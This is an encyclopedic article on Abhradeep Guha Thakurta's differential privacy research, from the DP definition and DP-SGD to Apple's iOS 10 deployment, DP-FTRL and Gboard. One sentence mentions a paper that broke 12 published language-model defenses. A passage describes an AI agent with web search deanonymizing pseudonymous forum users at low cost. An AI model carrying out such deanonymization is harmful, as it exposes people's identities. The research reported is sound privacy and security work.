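# Abhradeep Guha Thakurta's work on differential privacy and adaptive attacks on LLM defenses

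## Thakurta's career and what differential privacy guarantees

Abhradeep Guha Thakurta is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who works on differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. He is known for two bodies of work. The larger one studies how to train machine learning models under that limit and how much accuracy is lost as a result. It includes the training algorithm DP-FTRL and the system Apple shipped in iOS 10 to learn from what people type. The smaller and mostly later one tests protections by attacking them. Its most recent result is "The Attacker Moves Second", a joint paper from October 2025 that broke 12 published defenses of language models. Nearly all of his work is joint. The bibliography page *Abhradeep Thakurta* lists at least 103 papers from 2010 to 2025.

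Thakurta received his PhD from Pennsylvania State University in May 2013 under Adam Smith, according to Smith's *Curriculum vitae* (2026). Smith and Cynthia Dwork are two of the four researchers who introduced the definition of differential privacy in 2006. Thakurta then worked with Dwork and John Mitchell as a postdoc hosted jointly by Stanford and Microsoft Research Silicon Valley, according to his speaker profile, *Abhradeep Guha Thakurta*. He next worked at Yahoo Research and then at Apple. *Differential Privacy*, the notice for a conference talk by Thakurta (2017), describes him as the primary algorithm designer for differential privacy on iOS 10. By the time of that talk, he was an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he won a $600,000 National Science Foundation grant to open genome databases to researchers without exposing the people in them, according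 to UC Santa Cruz's *Data science researchers to tackle privacy challenges in genomics*. By 2021 he was at Google Brain, which Google later merged into Google DeepMind.

Thakurta was still at Google DeepMind in early 2026, according to Smith's CV, updated that February, and a paper from March. The paper, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026), is part of a sideline of his, using AI to find mathematical objects. It raised the lower bounds on nine Ramsey numbers (sizes beyond which every network must contain certain patterns) with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites code over many rounds. His most recent stated title, Staff Research Scientist, comes from *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025), a blog post on earlier work of the same kind. Outside his papers, he appears to have made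 no public statement on AI safety, alignment or governance; the nearest thing is a remark in that post that checking proofs will become a bottleneck as AI produces more of them.

### Why removing names does not protect people

Deleting names from a dataset does not protect the people in it, because the remaining facts, taken together, are often unique to one person. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then linked anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had released for a prediction contest, to public profiles on the film site IMDb. If Jane Smith gave a few films the same ratings on both sites at about the same time, an attacker can match the two records and see every other film she rated on Netflix.

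Attacks like this used to require neatly structured data or a patient investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked their LinkedIn pages, had a language model strip out everything that identified them directly, and gave the rest to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on the others. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn pages are not hiding, so they are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. That makes the low cost, $1 to $4 per profile, more worrying than the success rate.

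Before differential privacy, researchers tried subtler fixes. The best known is k-anonymity, which makes a table's entries less precise until each person's identifying details match those of at least k−1 others. All these schemes are vulnerable to composition attacks, in which the attacker combines the protected release with another source, as in the Netflix case. To rule out such attacks, a data holder would have to know everything attackers know now or might learn later, which is impossible.

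A trained model can leak its training data too, even if its developer never publishes that data. Nicolas Papernot, then also at Google Brain, and Thakurta explained how in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy*, a 2021 post for the US standards agency NIST. A model's parameters should capture general patterns ("patients who smoke are more likely to have heart disease") and not facts about individuals ("Jane Smith has heart disease"), but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. An attacker with access to the model's predictions can mount a membership inference attack, which tests whether Jane's record was in the training set. A longer version of the post, *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, adds that an attacker can build on this to extract data, by guessing possible records until one gives a strong enough membership signal. No attack is necessary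 for some older kinds of model, such as support vector machines, which in one standard form consist partly of actual training examples.

### The definition

Differential privacy puts a condition on the algorithm and makes no assumption about the attacker. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. Let A be a randomized algorithm, such as a training procedure with noise in it. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

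P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. When ε and δ are both 0, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

The guarantee is much weaker at ε = 8 than at ε = 1. Leaving δ aside, suppose some output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing when Jane's record is absent. With her record present, ε = 1 lets that chance rise to about 2.7 in 10,000, and ε = 8 lets it rise to nearly 30%. Or suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Jane is in the data. Seeing the output once can raise that to at most 73% under ε = 1 and 99.97% under ε = 8. A given algorithm may leak much less than its ε permits, but differential privacy guarantees only these upper limits.

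Practitioners generally accept looser values of ε for machine learning than for simple statistics. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide that Thakurta co-wrote, reports that analysts usually choose ε below 1 for a query such as an average but relax this to ε ≤ 10 for deep learning. Google Research's *Making ML models differentially private* (2023) reserves its top tier, "strong privacy guarantees", for ε ≤ 1.

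The δ term covers rare failures. In the worst case the inequality allows, each record has a probability δ of being exposed outright, so the expected number of exposures in a dataset of n records is δn. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is ten people. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/n. When the common mechanisms fail, the guarantee becomes somewhat weaker, but the record is not fully disclosed. Comparing two values of ε still requires looking at the δ for each. In a Gaussian noise example from the blog *Ted is writing things*, ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

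The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one training example, a person who contributed many examples gets much less protection than someone who contributed one. Ponomareva and colleagues consider someone with 20 examples in a dataset trained at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. That person's implied guarantee is ε = 40, which is too weak to be useful. Developers can instead treat everything from one user as a single record, which gives stronger protection but is harder to achieve.

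Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them. If a study finds that smokers get heart disease, anyone who knows that Jane smokes learns something about her, even if she wasn't in the study. Differential privacy doesn't prevent that inference. It also doesn't settle whether Jane consented or whether anyone should have collected the data.

### Noise, composition and who holds the data

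To satisfy the inequality, an algorithm adds noise in proportion to its sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. The Gaussian mechanism draws that noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where S is the sensitivity. This classical formula holds for ε below 1. Say a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so S = 1, and with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives σ ≈ 10.6. The noise is the same whether the hospital has 200 patients or 200,000. It swamps the first count and barely touches the second, which is why so much in private learning comes down to having enough data.

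Some quantities have no natural limit on sensitivity. For example, one enormous bill could shift a hospital's total billing by any amount. Analysts handle this by clipping, which means setting a cap and reducing any larger value to it before summing. A lower cap requires less noise but distorts the total more.

Privacy losses accumulate when the same data is analyzed repeatedly, a property known as composition. In the simplest bound, the ε values of the analyses add up, as do the δ values, so a hundred queries at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 10. Under tighter bounds, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. If each analysis uses a separate group of people, the overall loss is the largest individual loss. Differential privacy is also invariant to post-processing, which means that no computation on a private output can weaken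 its guarantee, provided the computation does not use the original data again.

All of this assumes that a trusted party holds the raw records and adds the noise, which is called the central model. In the local model, each device adds noise before it sends anything, so people don't have to trust anyone else with their raw records. UC Santa Cruz's *Protecting data privacy* quotes Thakurta on his version of this approach: "The data are intentionally a little bad." In the article's example, a phone whose owner has a family history of heart disease might report that the owner has none.

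In the textbook form of this idea, each phone sends its true yes or no with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise sends the opposite. A single report reveals little about its sender, but the server can correct the total because the rate of false answers is known. With a million phones at ε = 1, the corrected count has a standard error of about 960 people. A trusted server that held the true answers could publish the same count at the same ε with an error of between one and two people. The extra error comes from not having to trust the server, and it grows with the square root of the number of users.

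### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm picks a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction to move the parameters to reduce the error) and takes a small step that way. DP-SGD is a differentially private version of this algorithm. Papernot and Thakurta trace it to three papers, including one from 2014 by Raef Bassily, Smith and Thakurta.

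Suppose a hospital is training a model to predict which patients will be readmitted, and one training step draws 1,000 records, including Jane's. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each record and clips any gradient longer than a fixed length C, scaling it down to length C without changing its direction. If Jane's record is unusual and her gradient has length 7C, clipping divides it by seven. The algorithm then sums the 1,000 clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. Finally, it divides the noisy sum by the batch size, multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the model's parameters.

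Removing Jane's data changes the sum by at most C, so each step is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. The update uses only the noisy sum, so it is post-processing, and composing all the steps gives the guarantee for the finished model. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but it clips the batch average, which doesn't limit Jane's individual contribution.

To keep the same privacy guarantee, the noise added at each step has to grow with the square root of the number of steps. The copy of the post on NIST's site leaves out the square root, which would make long training runs appear to need far more noise than they do. The noise does not depend on how many gradients are summed, so it is smaller relative to the sum when batches are large. Papernot and Thakurta note that using the whole dataset at every step may give the best accuracy for a given level of privacy, if enough computation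 is available.

Privacy amplification by sampling reduces the privacy loss further. When each step draws its batch at random, an attacker cannot tell whether Jane's data was included, and for small ε a step that uses 1% of the data adds roughly 1% of the privacy loss that the noise alone would imply for her. The proof requires batches drawn uniformly at random, but many real training pipelines shuffle the data and work through it in order.

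### The case Papernot and Thakurta made

Papernot and Thakurta's 2021 post is both a tutorial and an argument, chiefly that good performance on new data doesn't show that a model has kept its training data private. They reason that good performance on new data describes the average case, while privacy is owed to everyone, including outliers. For example, a model can make accurate predictions for nearly all patients and still reveal information about one with an unusual record.

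A differentially private algorithm that fits its training data well is guaranteed to do well on new data from the same source, because it cannot have achieved that fit by memorizing individuals. The noise added for privacy makes the training data harder to fit, but once the algorithm has fitted it, this kind of generalization "comes for free", as Papernot and Thakurta put it.

They also present a second method, PATE, which Papernot had developed with other colleagues and which leaves the training procedure unchanged. The developer splits the data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on the label for a new example, and the algorithm adds noise to the vote counts before it releases the winning label. Jane's record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 180 of 200 teachers agree, neither that vote nor the noise is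 likely to change the result, and the privacy loss is very small. Thakurta had worked out the theory of a closely related scheme with Bassily and Om Thakkar in 2018.

Papernot and Thakurta acknowledge that computing a gradient for every example is slow, although newer software recovers most of the lost time. They also acknowledge that accuracy suffers most where data are scarce. For example, a hospital has few patients with any given rare disease, and an algorithm that must not depend on any one of them will struggle to learn from so small a group. I don't expect a better algorithm to remove this problem entirely, because the guarantee is meant to hide any pattern that only one patient shows.

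The remaining obstacle is choosing ε. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, but the definition does not specify how small it must be, and Papernot and Thakurta concede that useful models often need values that offer little protection in theory. They suggest that developers attack their own models to learn how much a particular adversary could extract in practice. They write that such attacks help interpret the guarantee but cannot replace it, because each attack tests only one adversary, while the guarantee covers all of them.

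## The cost of privacy in theory, and Apple's deployment (2010–2019)

Noise makes a model less accurate, and much of Thakurta's work in the 2010s was on how much accuracy a private algorithm has to give up. The usual measure is excess risk, which is how much a trained model's average loss (its error) exceeds that of the best model in its class. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) gave a private algorithm for a broad class of models with an excess risk of about √p/(εn), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no private algorithm can do better on every dataset.

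### The cost on the training data

Empirical risk minimization means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta assumed that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that going downhill leads to the best parameters), that no single example's loss changes too steeply, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Support vector machines and logistic regression fit these assumptions, but neural networks don't because their losses are not convex. Even simple problems of this kind can leak data. For example, the median of a list of salaries is the number with the smallest total distance to all of them, and it is usually somebody's actual salary.

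Their algorithm is an early version of DP-SGD that uses one randomly drawn example at each step. If a step takes the parameters outside the allowed region, the algorithm moves them to the nearest point inside it. It doesn't need to clip gradients, because the assumption about steepness limits their length. It takes about n² steps for n examples, which is a trillion steps for a million examples.

The privacy guarantee can hold over this many steps because two effects cancel. Amplification by sampling cuts the privacy loss at each step by a factor of about n, and under the tighter composition bounds, n² steps multiply that loss by only about n. Each step therefore needs little more noise than a single use of one example would.

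For losses with sharp corners, such as those of medians and support vector machines, the best earlier algorithms had an excess risk of about √p/(ε√n). With a million examples, that is 1,000 times as large. Other researchers had suggested rounding off the corners first, but Bassily, Smith and Thakurta showed that this doesn't remove the extra error.

To prove that no private algorithm can do better, they used a problem whose solution reveals the averages of the data. Each record is a list of p facts, and the best parameters point in the direction of the average record, so an algorithm that gets close to those parameters has estimated p averages. Earlier work had shown that if such estimates are too accurate, an attacker can work out who is in the data. Any private algorithm must therefore leave enough error to prevent this, about √p/(εn).

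Setting δ to 0 raises the lowest possible excess risk to about p/(εn). For a model with 10,000 parameters, that is about 100 times the lowest risk possible with a positive δ.

### The cost on new data

What usually matters is how a model does on new examples, and there even a non-private algorithm has an excess risk of about 1/√n, because it has seen only n examples. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, proved that the best a private algorithm can do on new data is about

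1/√n + √p/(εn).

The first term is the error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy from the 2014 paper.

If a hospital trains a model on a million records at ε = 1, the first term, the error from limited data, is 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 parameters the second term is 0.0001, so privacy adds little error. With 10 billion parameters it is 0.1, a hundred times the first term. The two terms are equal when p = ε²n, which here means a million parameters. A stricter guarantee of ε = 0.1 would lower that number to 10,000.

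With a million parameters and a million records, the best earlier bound was 0.03, and the new one is 0.002. One earlier proof relied on the generalization that comes with differential privacy, which is too weak to give the best rate. Bassily and colleagues instead measured how much the model's loss on any example could change if one training record were different. More steps reduce the training loss but make the model more sensitive to each record, and the batches have to be large enough to keep the noise small. Balancing these requires about a billion gradient computations in the hospital's case, down from a trillion in 2014. A follow-up, *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020), reached the optimal rates with a number of computations that grows only in proportion to n.

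These results don't apply directly to neural networks. Large networks trained with differential privacy perform better than the second term would imply, and Thakurta and others studied why in 2022.

### Paying less when few features matter

The √p in these bounds is a worst case. *Private Empirical Risk Minimization Beyond the Worst Case* (Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang, 2014) showed that the added error can be far smaller when the set of allowed parameters has a favorable shape. Its main example, also published as a shorter paper in 2015, is the LASSO, a kind of linear regression that caps the sum of the parameters' absolute values. The cap pushes most parameters to zero, which suits problems such as predicting a disease from a very large number of genetic markers when only a few matter.

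Under this cap, the allowed region has 2p corners, each of which puts all the weight, positive or negative, on a single feature. The older Frank–Wolfe algorithm scores every corner by how much a small move toward it would reduce the loss, then moves toward the best one. The private version picks a corner at random, with odds that strongly favor high scores. It only has to hide which corner it picked, whereas noisy gradient descent has to add noise to all p parameters. Hiding the choice of corner reduces accuracy by an amount that grows with the logarithm of p.

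The resulting excess risk is about log(np/δ)/(εn)^(2/3), which Talwar and colleagues proved is close to the best possible. For the hospital with 10 billion parameters and δ = 10⁻⁸, it comes to about 0.006, again ignoring constants. The general bound was 0.1 even without its logarithms, and would be higher here because an example with billions of features can have a very long gradient. *SoK* (2024), a review of private linear models, notes that the method computes gradients over the whole dataset at every step, which can waste privacy budget. Later versions use samples instead.

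For other shapes, Talwar and colleagues used mirror descent, a form of gradient descent adapted to the shape of the region. This replaces √p with the region's Gaussian width, which measures how far the region extends in a random direction. For the LASSO with 10 billion parameters, the width is under 7, compared with 100,000 for √p.

In several earlier papers, Thakurta had looked for helpful structure. Smith and Thakurta used feature selections that stay the same when a few records change. This can give a lower error than the private LASSO, but it needs assumptions about the data that often fail. Prateek Jain and Thakurta designed an interactive scheme for kernel methods, which work in very high-dimensional spaces. They also used mirror descent to answer a stream of database queries privately.

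### How Apple counted emojis

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local differential privacy to learn how people use their devices. The speaker biography calls Thakurta the primary algorithm designer for iOS 10, and three US patents from 2017 list him as first inventor. Two are on learning new words, and the third is on counting emojis and deep links, which open a particular page inside an app. Apple's account, *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, lists its author as "Differential Privacy Team, Apple", so it doesn't show who designed which part. MacRumors covered that account in *Here's How Apple Improves the iOS and Mac User Experience* in December 2017, after Thakurta had left for Santa Cruz.

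The main algorithm is Count Mean Sketch. Suppose Jane has agreed to share usage data and types a heart. Her phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each function assigns every emoji a position from 1 to 1,024, and several emojis can share a position. If the chosen function assigns the heart to position 31, the phone writes a string of 1,024 bits with a 1 at position 31 and 0 everywhere else. It then flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is about 0.12 at the ε = 4 that Apple chose for emojis. The exponent is ε/2 because a different emoji would change two bits. Finally, the phone sends the noisy string and the number of the hash function.

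The string now contains about 120 ones, and Jane's true position is among them 88% of the time. A single report at ε = 4 offers much less protection against an attacker who already knows a lot. For someone who thinks all 2,600 emojis in Apple's dictionary are equally likely, the probability of the right one typically rises from 0.04% to only about 0.3%. But someone who has already narrowed it down to two emojis will become 98% sure of the right one more than three-quarters of the time.

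The server keeps a table with one row for each hash function. It corrects each report for the known rate of flipping, then adds it to its row. To count hearts, it looks up the heart's position in every row, averages those cells and subtracts what other emojis in the same positions would contribute. With a million reports, Apple's error formula gives a standard error of about 430. The server can count an emoji that makes up 1% of reports to within a few percent, but it can't distinguish one that people used 200 times from noise.

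A variant sends a single noisy bit instead of 1,024 and is slightly less accurate. Apple used it to find websites that drain batteries or use too much memory. New words are harder to find because the server has no list to check, and there are 52¹⁰ possible ten-letter strings of upper- and lower-case English letters. Phones therefore also send a noisy fragment of each word, tagged with a short code computed from the whole word, and the server joins common fragments with matching tags. Apple found "bruh", "Despacito" and "wyd", among others, this way. Thakurta worked on the theory of the same problem with Raef Bassily, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer. One of their algorithms in *Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters* (2017) builds up common items one bit at a time and drops any prefix too rare to begin a common item.

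### The dispute over Apple's privacy budget

Apple did not at first publish its values of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by reverse-engineering the software. Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in research. But in principle a device could send two new words a day at 2 each, ten deep links at 1 each, one emoji and one search record, for a daily total of 16, or 480 in a month. A new allowance arrived every day and any unused part carried over, so the total had no limit over time. The actual maximums were 6 a day on Macs, which did not yet send deep links, and 14 on iPhones, because iOS 10.1.1 allowed fewer new words.

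Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an ε of 14 a day could mean. If a phone reported every day on whether its owner had a one-in-a-million disease, Apple's analysts could be 50% sure after one report and almost certain after two. This exaggerates the risk of exposing any one fact, because the 14 is a sum over different kinds of data and 10 of it comes from deep links. In a later version of macOS, Tang and colleagues found a separate limit for health records of two a week, at ε = 1 each. At that rate, analysts could still be 50% sure after seven weeks in the worst case.

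Apple told Wired that the figures were wrong. It said the researchers had added up different kinds of data as if someone could link them to one person, that Apple doesn't link them this way, and that users had to opt in. In an account published that December, Apple gave some of its settings, including ε = 4 per emoji, and mentioned a daily limit on records for each use. It also said it discards IP addresses and any link between records. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, had already answered that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing.

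Korolova's argument is stronger. The local model's main attraction is that people don't have to trust the server, but a daily limit doesn't cap the total privacy loss over a year. A lifetime limit was also feasible. According to Wired, Google's comparable system for Chrome, RAPPOR, had a stated maximum privacy loss of 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime. Researchers at Imperial College London later showed that an attacker could infer people's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data collected under Apple's scheme, as Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*.

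Tang and colleagues also cite Thakurta's 2017 conference talk as one of several calls for Apple to disclose its privacy budget, but the talk's published abstract contains no such call. The abstract describes the technical problems of deployment and includes a disclaimer that the details are independent of any company's system. Unless he said more in the talk itself, there is no good reason to count him among Apple's critics.

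### What anonymity adds

Apple's defense rested partly on anonymity, and Thakurta later helped work out how much privacy anonymity can add. *Amplification by Shuffling* (Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) considers a system in which each device adds its own noise, and a trusted intermediary then removes identifying information from the reports and shuffles them. Suppose a million phones answer a yes-or-no question at ε = 1. After shuffling, an observer learns only how many said yes. About 27% of the answers are false, and the number of false answers varies by hundreds from one run to the next, so any one person's answer makes no visible difference.

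For small ε, shuffling n reports gives a central guarantee of about ε√(log(1/δ)/n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.004 for a million reports with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The local model is so inaccurate partly because the devices together add far more noise than a trusted server would need.

The gain depends on reports being unlinkable, including over time, and on all devices adding noise in the same way. If groups of devices add noise differently, each group gets only the gain for its own size. The local ε also has to be small, because the general bound contains a factor of (e^ε − 1)e^(2ε), which is about 13 at ε = 1 and 160,000 at ε = 4. At Apple's setting for emojis, this bound would give no improvement with fewer than roughly 30 billion reports. A much better bound was already available for yes-or-no answers, and later papers, including *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification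 via Shuffling* (2025), tightened the general analysis.

Apple's server shuffles the records for each use, but Apple runs that server, so shuffling can strengthen the guarantee only against people who see the data afterward. Against Apple itself, users' only protection is the noise their own phones added. The daily renewal of the privacy budget is a separate problem, and Erlingsson and colleagues offered a solution for facts that rarely change, such as whether someone has a particular app. In their method, the privacy loss depends on how often the fact changes and grows only slowly with that number, so reporting every day for a year need not cause 365 times the privacy loss of reporting for one day.

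Counting emojis takes one message from each phone, but training a model under local differential privacy usually takes many rounds of communication. In 2017, Smith, Thakurta and Jalaj Upadhyay found ways to train some models with little or no interaction, and gave evidence that eliminating interaction reduces accuracy. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Non-interactive Local Model of Differential Privacy* (2020) continued this work.

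Amplification by sampling is also hard to use when training across many phones, because it requires a random and secret choice of who takes part in each step. In *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, Feldman, Mironov, Thakurta and colleagues (2018) found another source of amplification for smooth convex losses. It works even if the order of participants is fixed and public, as long as nobody sees the model until training ends. Each noisy step after a person's own helps hide their contribution, so in a single pass over n people, the first person's privacy loss is only 1/n of the last person's.

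## Training neural networks with privacy (2020–2026)

Amplification by iteration works only for convex losses, so DP-SGD on neural networks still needs random batches to keep its noise low. A server that trains a model on phones cannot arrange such batches. In federated learning, which Google introduced in 2017, each phone computes a model update from its own data and sends only the update. Phones take part when they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the server has little control over which ones are available. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, consider a training step that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server must either use all of them, in which case the selection is not random, or pause training until more are available.

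In 2020, Thakurta and four colleagues proposed a partial solution called random check-ins, in which the phones themselves randomize when they take part. It would have required complex changes to Google's systems, and it still depended on a large supply of phones.

### DP-FTRL and its tree

In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021), Kairouz, McMahan, Thakurta and three co-authors removed the need for random batches. Their algorithm, DP-FTRL, is named after "follow the regularized leader", an older method that picks, at each step, the parameters that look best on all the data already seen, with a penalty for moving too far.

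In basic gradient descent, the model equals its starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far, so an accurate running sum matters more than accurate individual gradients. DP-SGD adds fresh noise to every gradient, and all of that noise accumulates in the sum. DP-FTRL instead stores partial sums in a binary tree and adds noise to those.

Suppose training makes one pass over 1,024 gradients. Each gradient is a leaf of the tree, and each node above the leaves holds the sum of the two nodes below it, so the root holds the sum of all 1,024. At each step, the algorithm computes a clipped gradient at the current model and adds it to its leaf and to every node above that leaf. Each node also has its own noise, drawn once. To get the running sum, the algorithm adds the noisy sums from the fewest finished nodes that together cover every gradient so far. To get the next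 model, it multiplies the running sum by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the starting parameters.

If adding independent noise of variance σ² to each gradient gives the desired privacy guarantee, the sum of the first 1,023 gradients has a noise variance of 1,023σ². In the tree, each gradient is included in 11 nodes, so each node needs noise of variance 11σ² for the same guarantee. But the sum of the first 1,023 gradients uses only 10 nodes (those covering 512, 256, 128, ..., 1 gradients), so its noise variance is 110σ². The typical error therefore falls from about 32σ to about 10σ.

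The tree does worse on short runs. With eight gradients, each gradient sits in four nodes and the sum of the first seven uses three nodes, so the sum's noise has a variance of 12σ², against 7σ² with independent noise. The two methods are about even at 32 gradients. The tree's noise also jumps from step to step, because some sums need many nodes and others need one. The sum of all 1,024 gradients, for example, uses only the root and has a variance of 11σ². Kairouz and colleagues suspect these jumps are why DP-FTRL works better with momentum, which averages each update with earlier ones and smooths the noise.

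This guarantee holds no matter who took part when or how the data is ordered, even if an attacker chose the order. It also holds for non-convex losses.

Other researchers had invented the tree in 2010 and 2011 to publish running counts. Smith and Thakurta brought it to machine learning in 2013, for online learning, in which a model must predict each example before learning from it. They proved that the privacy guarantee still holds when each input depends on earlier outputs. Training needs this because every gradient depends on the current model, which depends on all the earlier noisy sums. DP-FTRL simplified their algorithm and improved its error bound by a factor of √ε.

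DP-FTRL's proven accuracy is short of the best possible. For general convex losses, its excess risk on new data is about 1/√n + p^(1/4)/√(εn). For the hospital with a million records and 10,000 parameters at ε = 1, the bound is 0.011, ten times the optimal rate. In exchange, DP-FTRL needs only one pass over the data and no amplification. Kairouz and colleagues left open whether a single-pass algorithm of this kind could reach the optimum.

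### The comparison with DP-SGD

In practice, DP-FTRL did better than its bound suggests. Kairouz and colleagues tested it on three image datasets (MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10) and on next-word prediction with posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. On the images, DP-SGD without amplification was less accurate at the loosest privacy guarantee tested than amplified DP-SGD was at the strictest.

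With equal computation, DP-FTRL beat amplified DP-SGD only at larger values of ε. With batches four times as large, DP-FTRL almost always matched or beat amplified DP-SGD. On Stack Overflow, a model trained without privacy predicted 25.15% of words correctly. To reach 24.5%, DP-FTRL needed fewer users per round than DP-SGD at every ε up to 50. To reach 23%, it needed fewer only above ε = 8.8. These user counts are partly extrapolated, since they assume accuracy stays the same when noise and the number of users grow together.

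The version published at the ICML conference contained an error in its privacy analysis. When one tree spans several passes over the data, the same person contributes to several leaves and can contribute more than once to the nodes above them. The analysis did not account for this, so it understated the privacy loss. The correction changed the results for the three image sets. In long runs, DP-FTRL now overtakes amplified DP-SGD at a larger ε than first reported, though still below 15, while the crossover in short runs is unchanged.

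Published results for DP-SGD often have a similar flaw. Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* that many researchers shuffle their data but calculate ε as if they had sampled each batch independently. They did the same for their own DP-SGD baseline to reproduce the best earlier results. Such comparisons tend to make DP-SGD look better than it is.

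### Gboard

Google first used DP-FTRL in a product when it trained a model to predict the next word for people typing in Spanish on Gboard, its phone keyboard. The model had about 1.3 million parameters and was trained for 2,000 rounds over six days. Each round used 6,500 phones, and each phone took part at most once every 24 hours. In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta announced the model as, to their knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal DP guarantee. The guarantee covers everything on a phone rather than just single examples.

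They stated the guarantee as ρ = 0.81 in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant suited to Gaussian noise. They noted that the 2020 US census had used a weaker guarantee, ρ = 2.63. This comparison is not very informative, because the census had to publish a vast number of statistics from its privacy budget, while Gboard's covers one small model. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, restated the guarantee as ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which allows the probability of an output to rise by a factor of more than 7,000.

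The guide *How to DP-fy ML* sorts such numbers into three tiers: strong up to ε = 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak above that unless developers have other evidence of privacy. By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with guarantees in all three tiers, from ε = 0.994 to ε = 13.69. The models with the strongest guarantees cover Portuguese in Brazil and Spanish in Latin America. The Brazilian model needed more than 12,000 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Such limits are harder to meet with smaller populations, which is the same problem the hospital has with rare diseases.

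Xu and Zhang report that the private models did about as well with users as the models they replaced, or better. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes twenty of the private models. Thakurta is not an author of that paper, but Xu and Zhang credit him among those who worked on the research and algorithms.

Two limits resemble those of Apple's system. Each ε covers one model, and Google has trained successive Spanish models for Spain at 8.9, 5.37 and 3.42. Someone whose phone took part in all three would have a combined ε of about 17.7 under the simplest bound, which is a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also follows the central model of differential privacy, because Google's server adds the noise. Keeping the raw text on the phone reduces what Google receives, but users must still trust that server. For some models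 Google also uses secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined update.

### From trees to matrices

The tree is one of many ways to correlate noise. Let g be the list of gradients and A the matrix with ones on and below its diagonal, so that Ag is the list of running sums. The matrix factorization mechanism splits A into a product BC, adds independent noise z to Cg, and multiplies by B:

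B(Cg + z) = Ag + Bz.

The noise z has to grow with the largest change one gradient can make to Cg. In a single pass, that is the length of C's longest column. The error in each running sum depends on the size of z and the length of the matching row of B. Shorter columns in C mean longer rows in B, so the task is to find the B and C that best balance the two. If C leaves the gradients unchanged, the result is DP-SGD without amplification. In the tree, each row of C adds up the gradients under one node.

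A simple alternative subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise at every step. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a monograph with Thakurta among its twelve authors, uses this scheme to explain why correlation helps. For 1,024 steps, its formula gives 31/32 as a good value of λ. The variance in the running sum is then at most about 32σ², less than a third of the tree's 110σ². The scheme's variance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the tree does better beyond roughly 100,000 steps. A more elaborate pattern beats both, with a variance of about 11σ² for 1,024 steps. At each step it subtracts half the noise drawn one step earlier, an eighth of the noise from two steps earlier, a sixteenth from three steps earlier, and so on.

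Correlated noise makes individual gradients less accurate. In a 40-step example in the monograph, it raised the average error in each gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut the error in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

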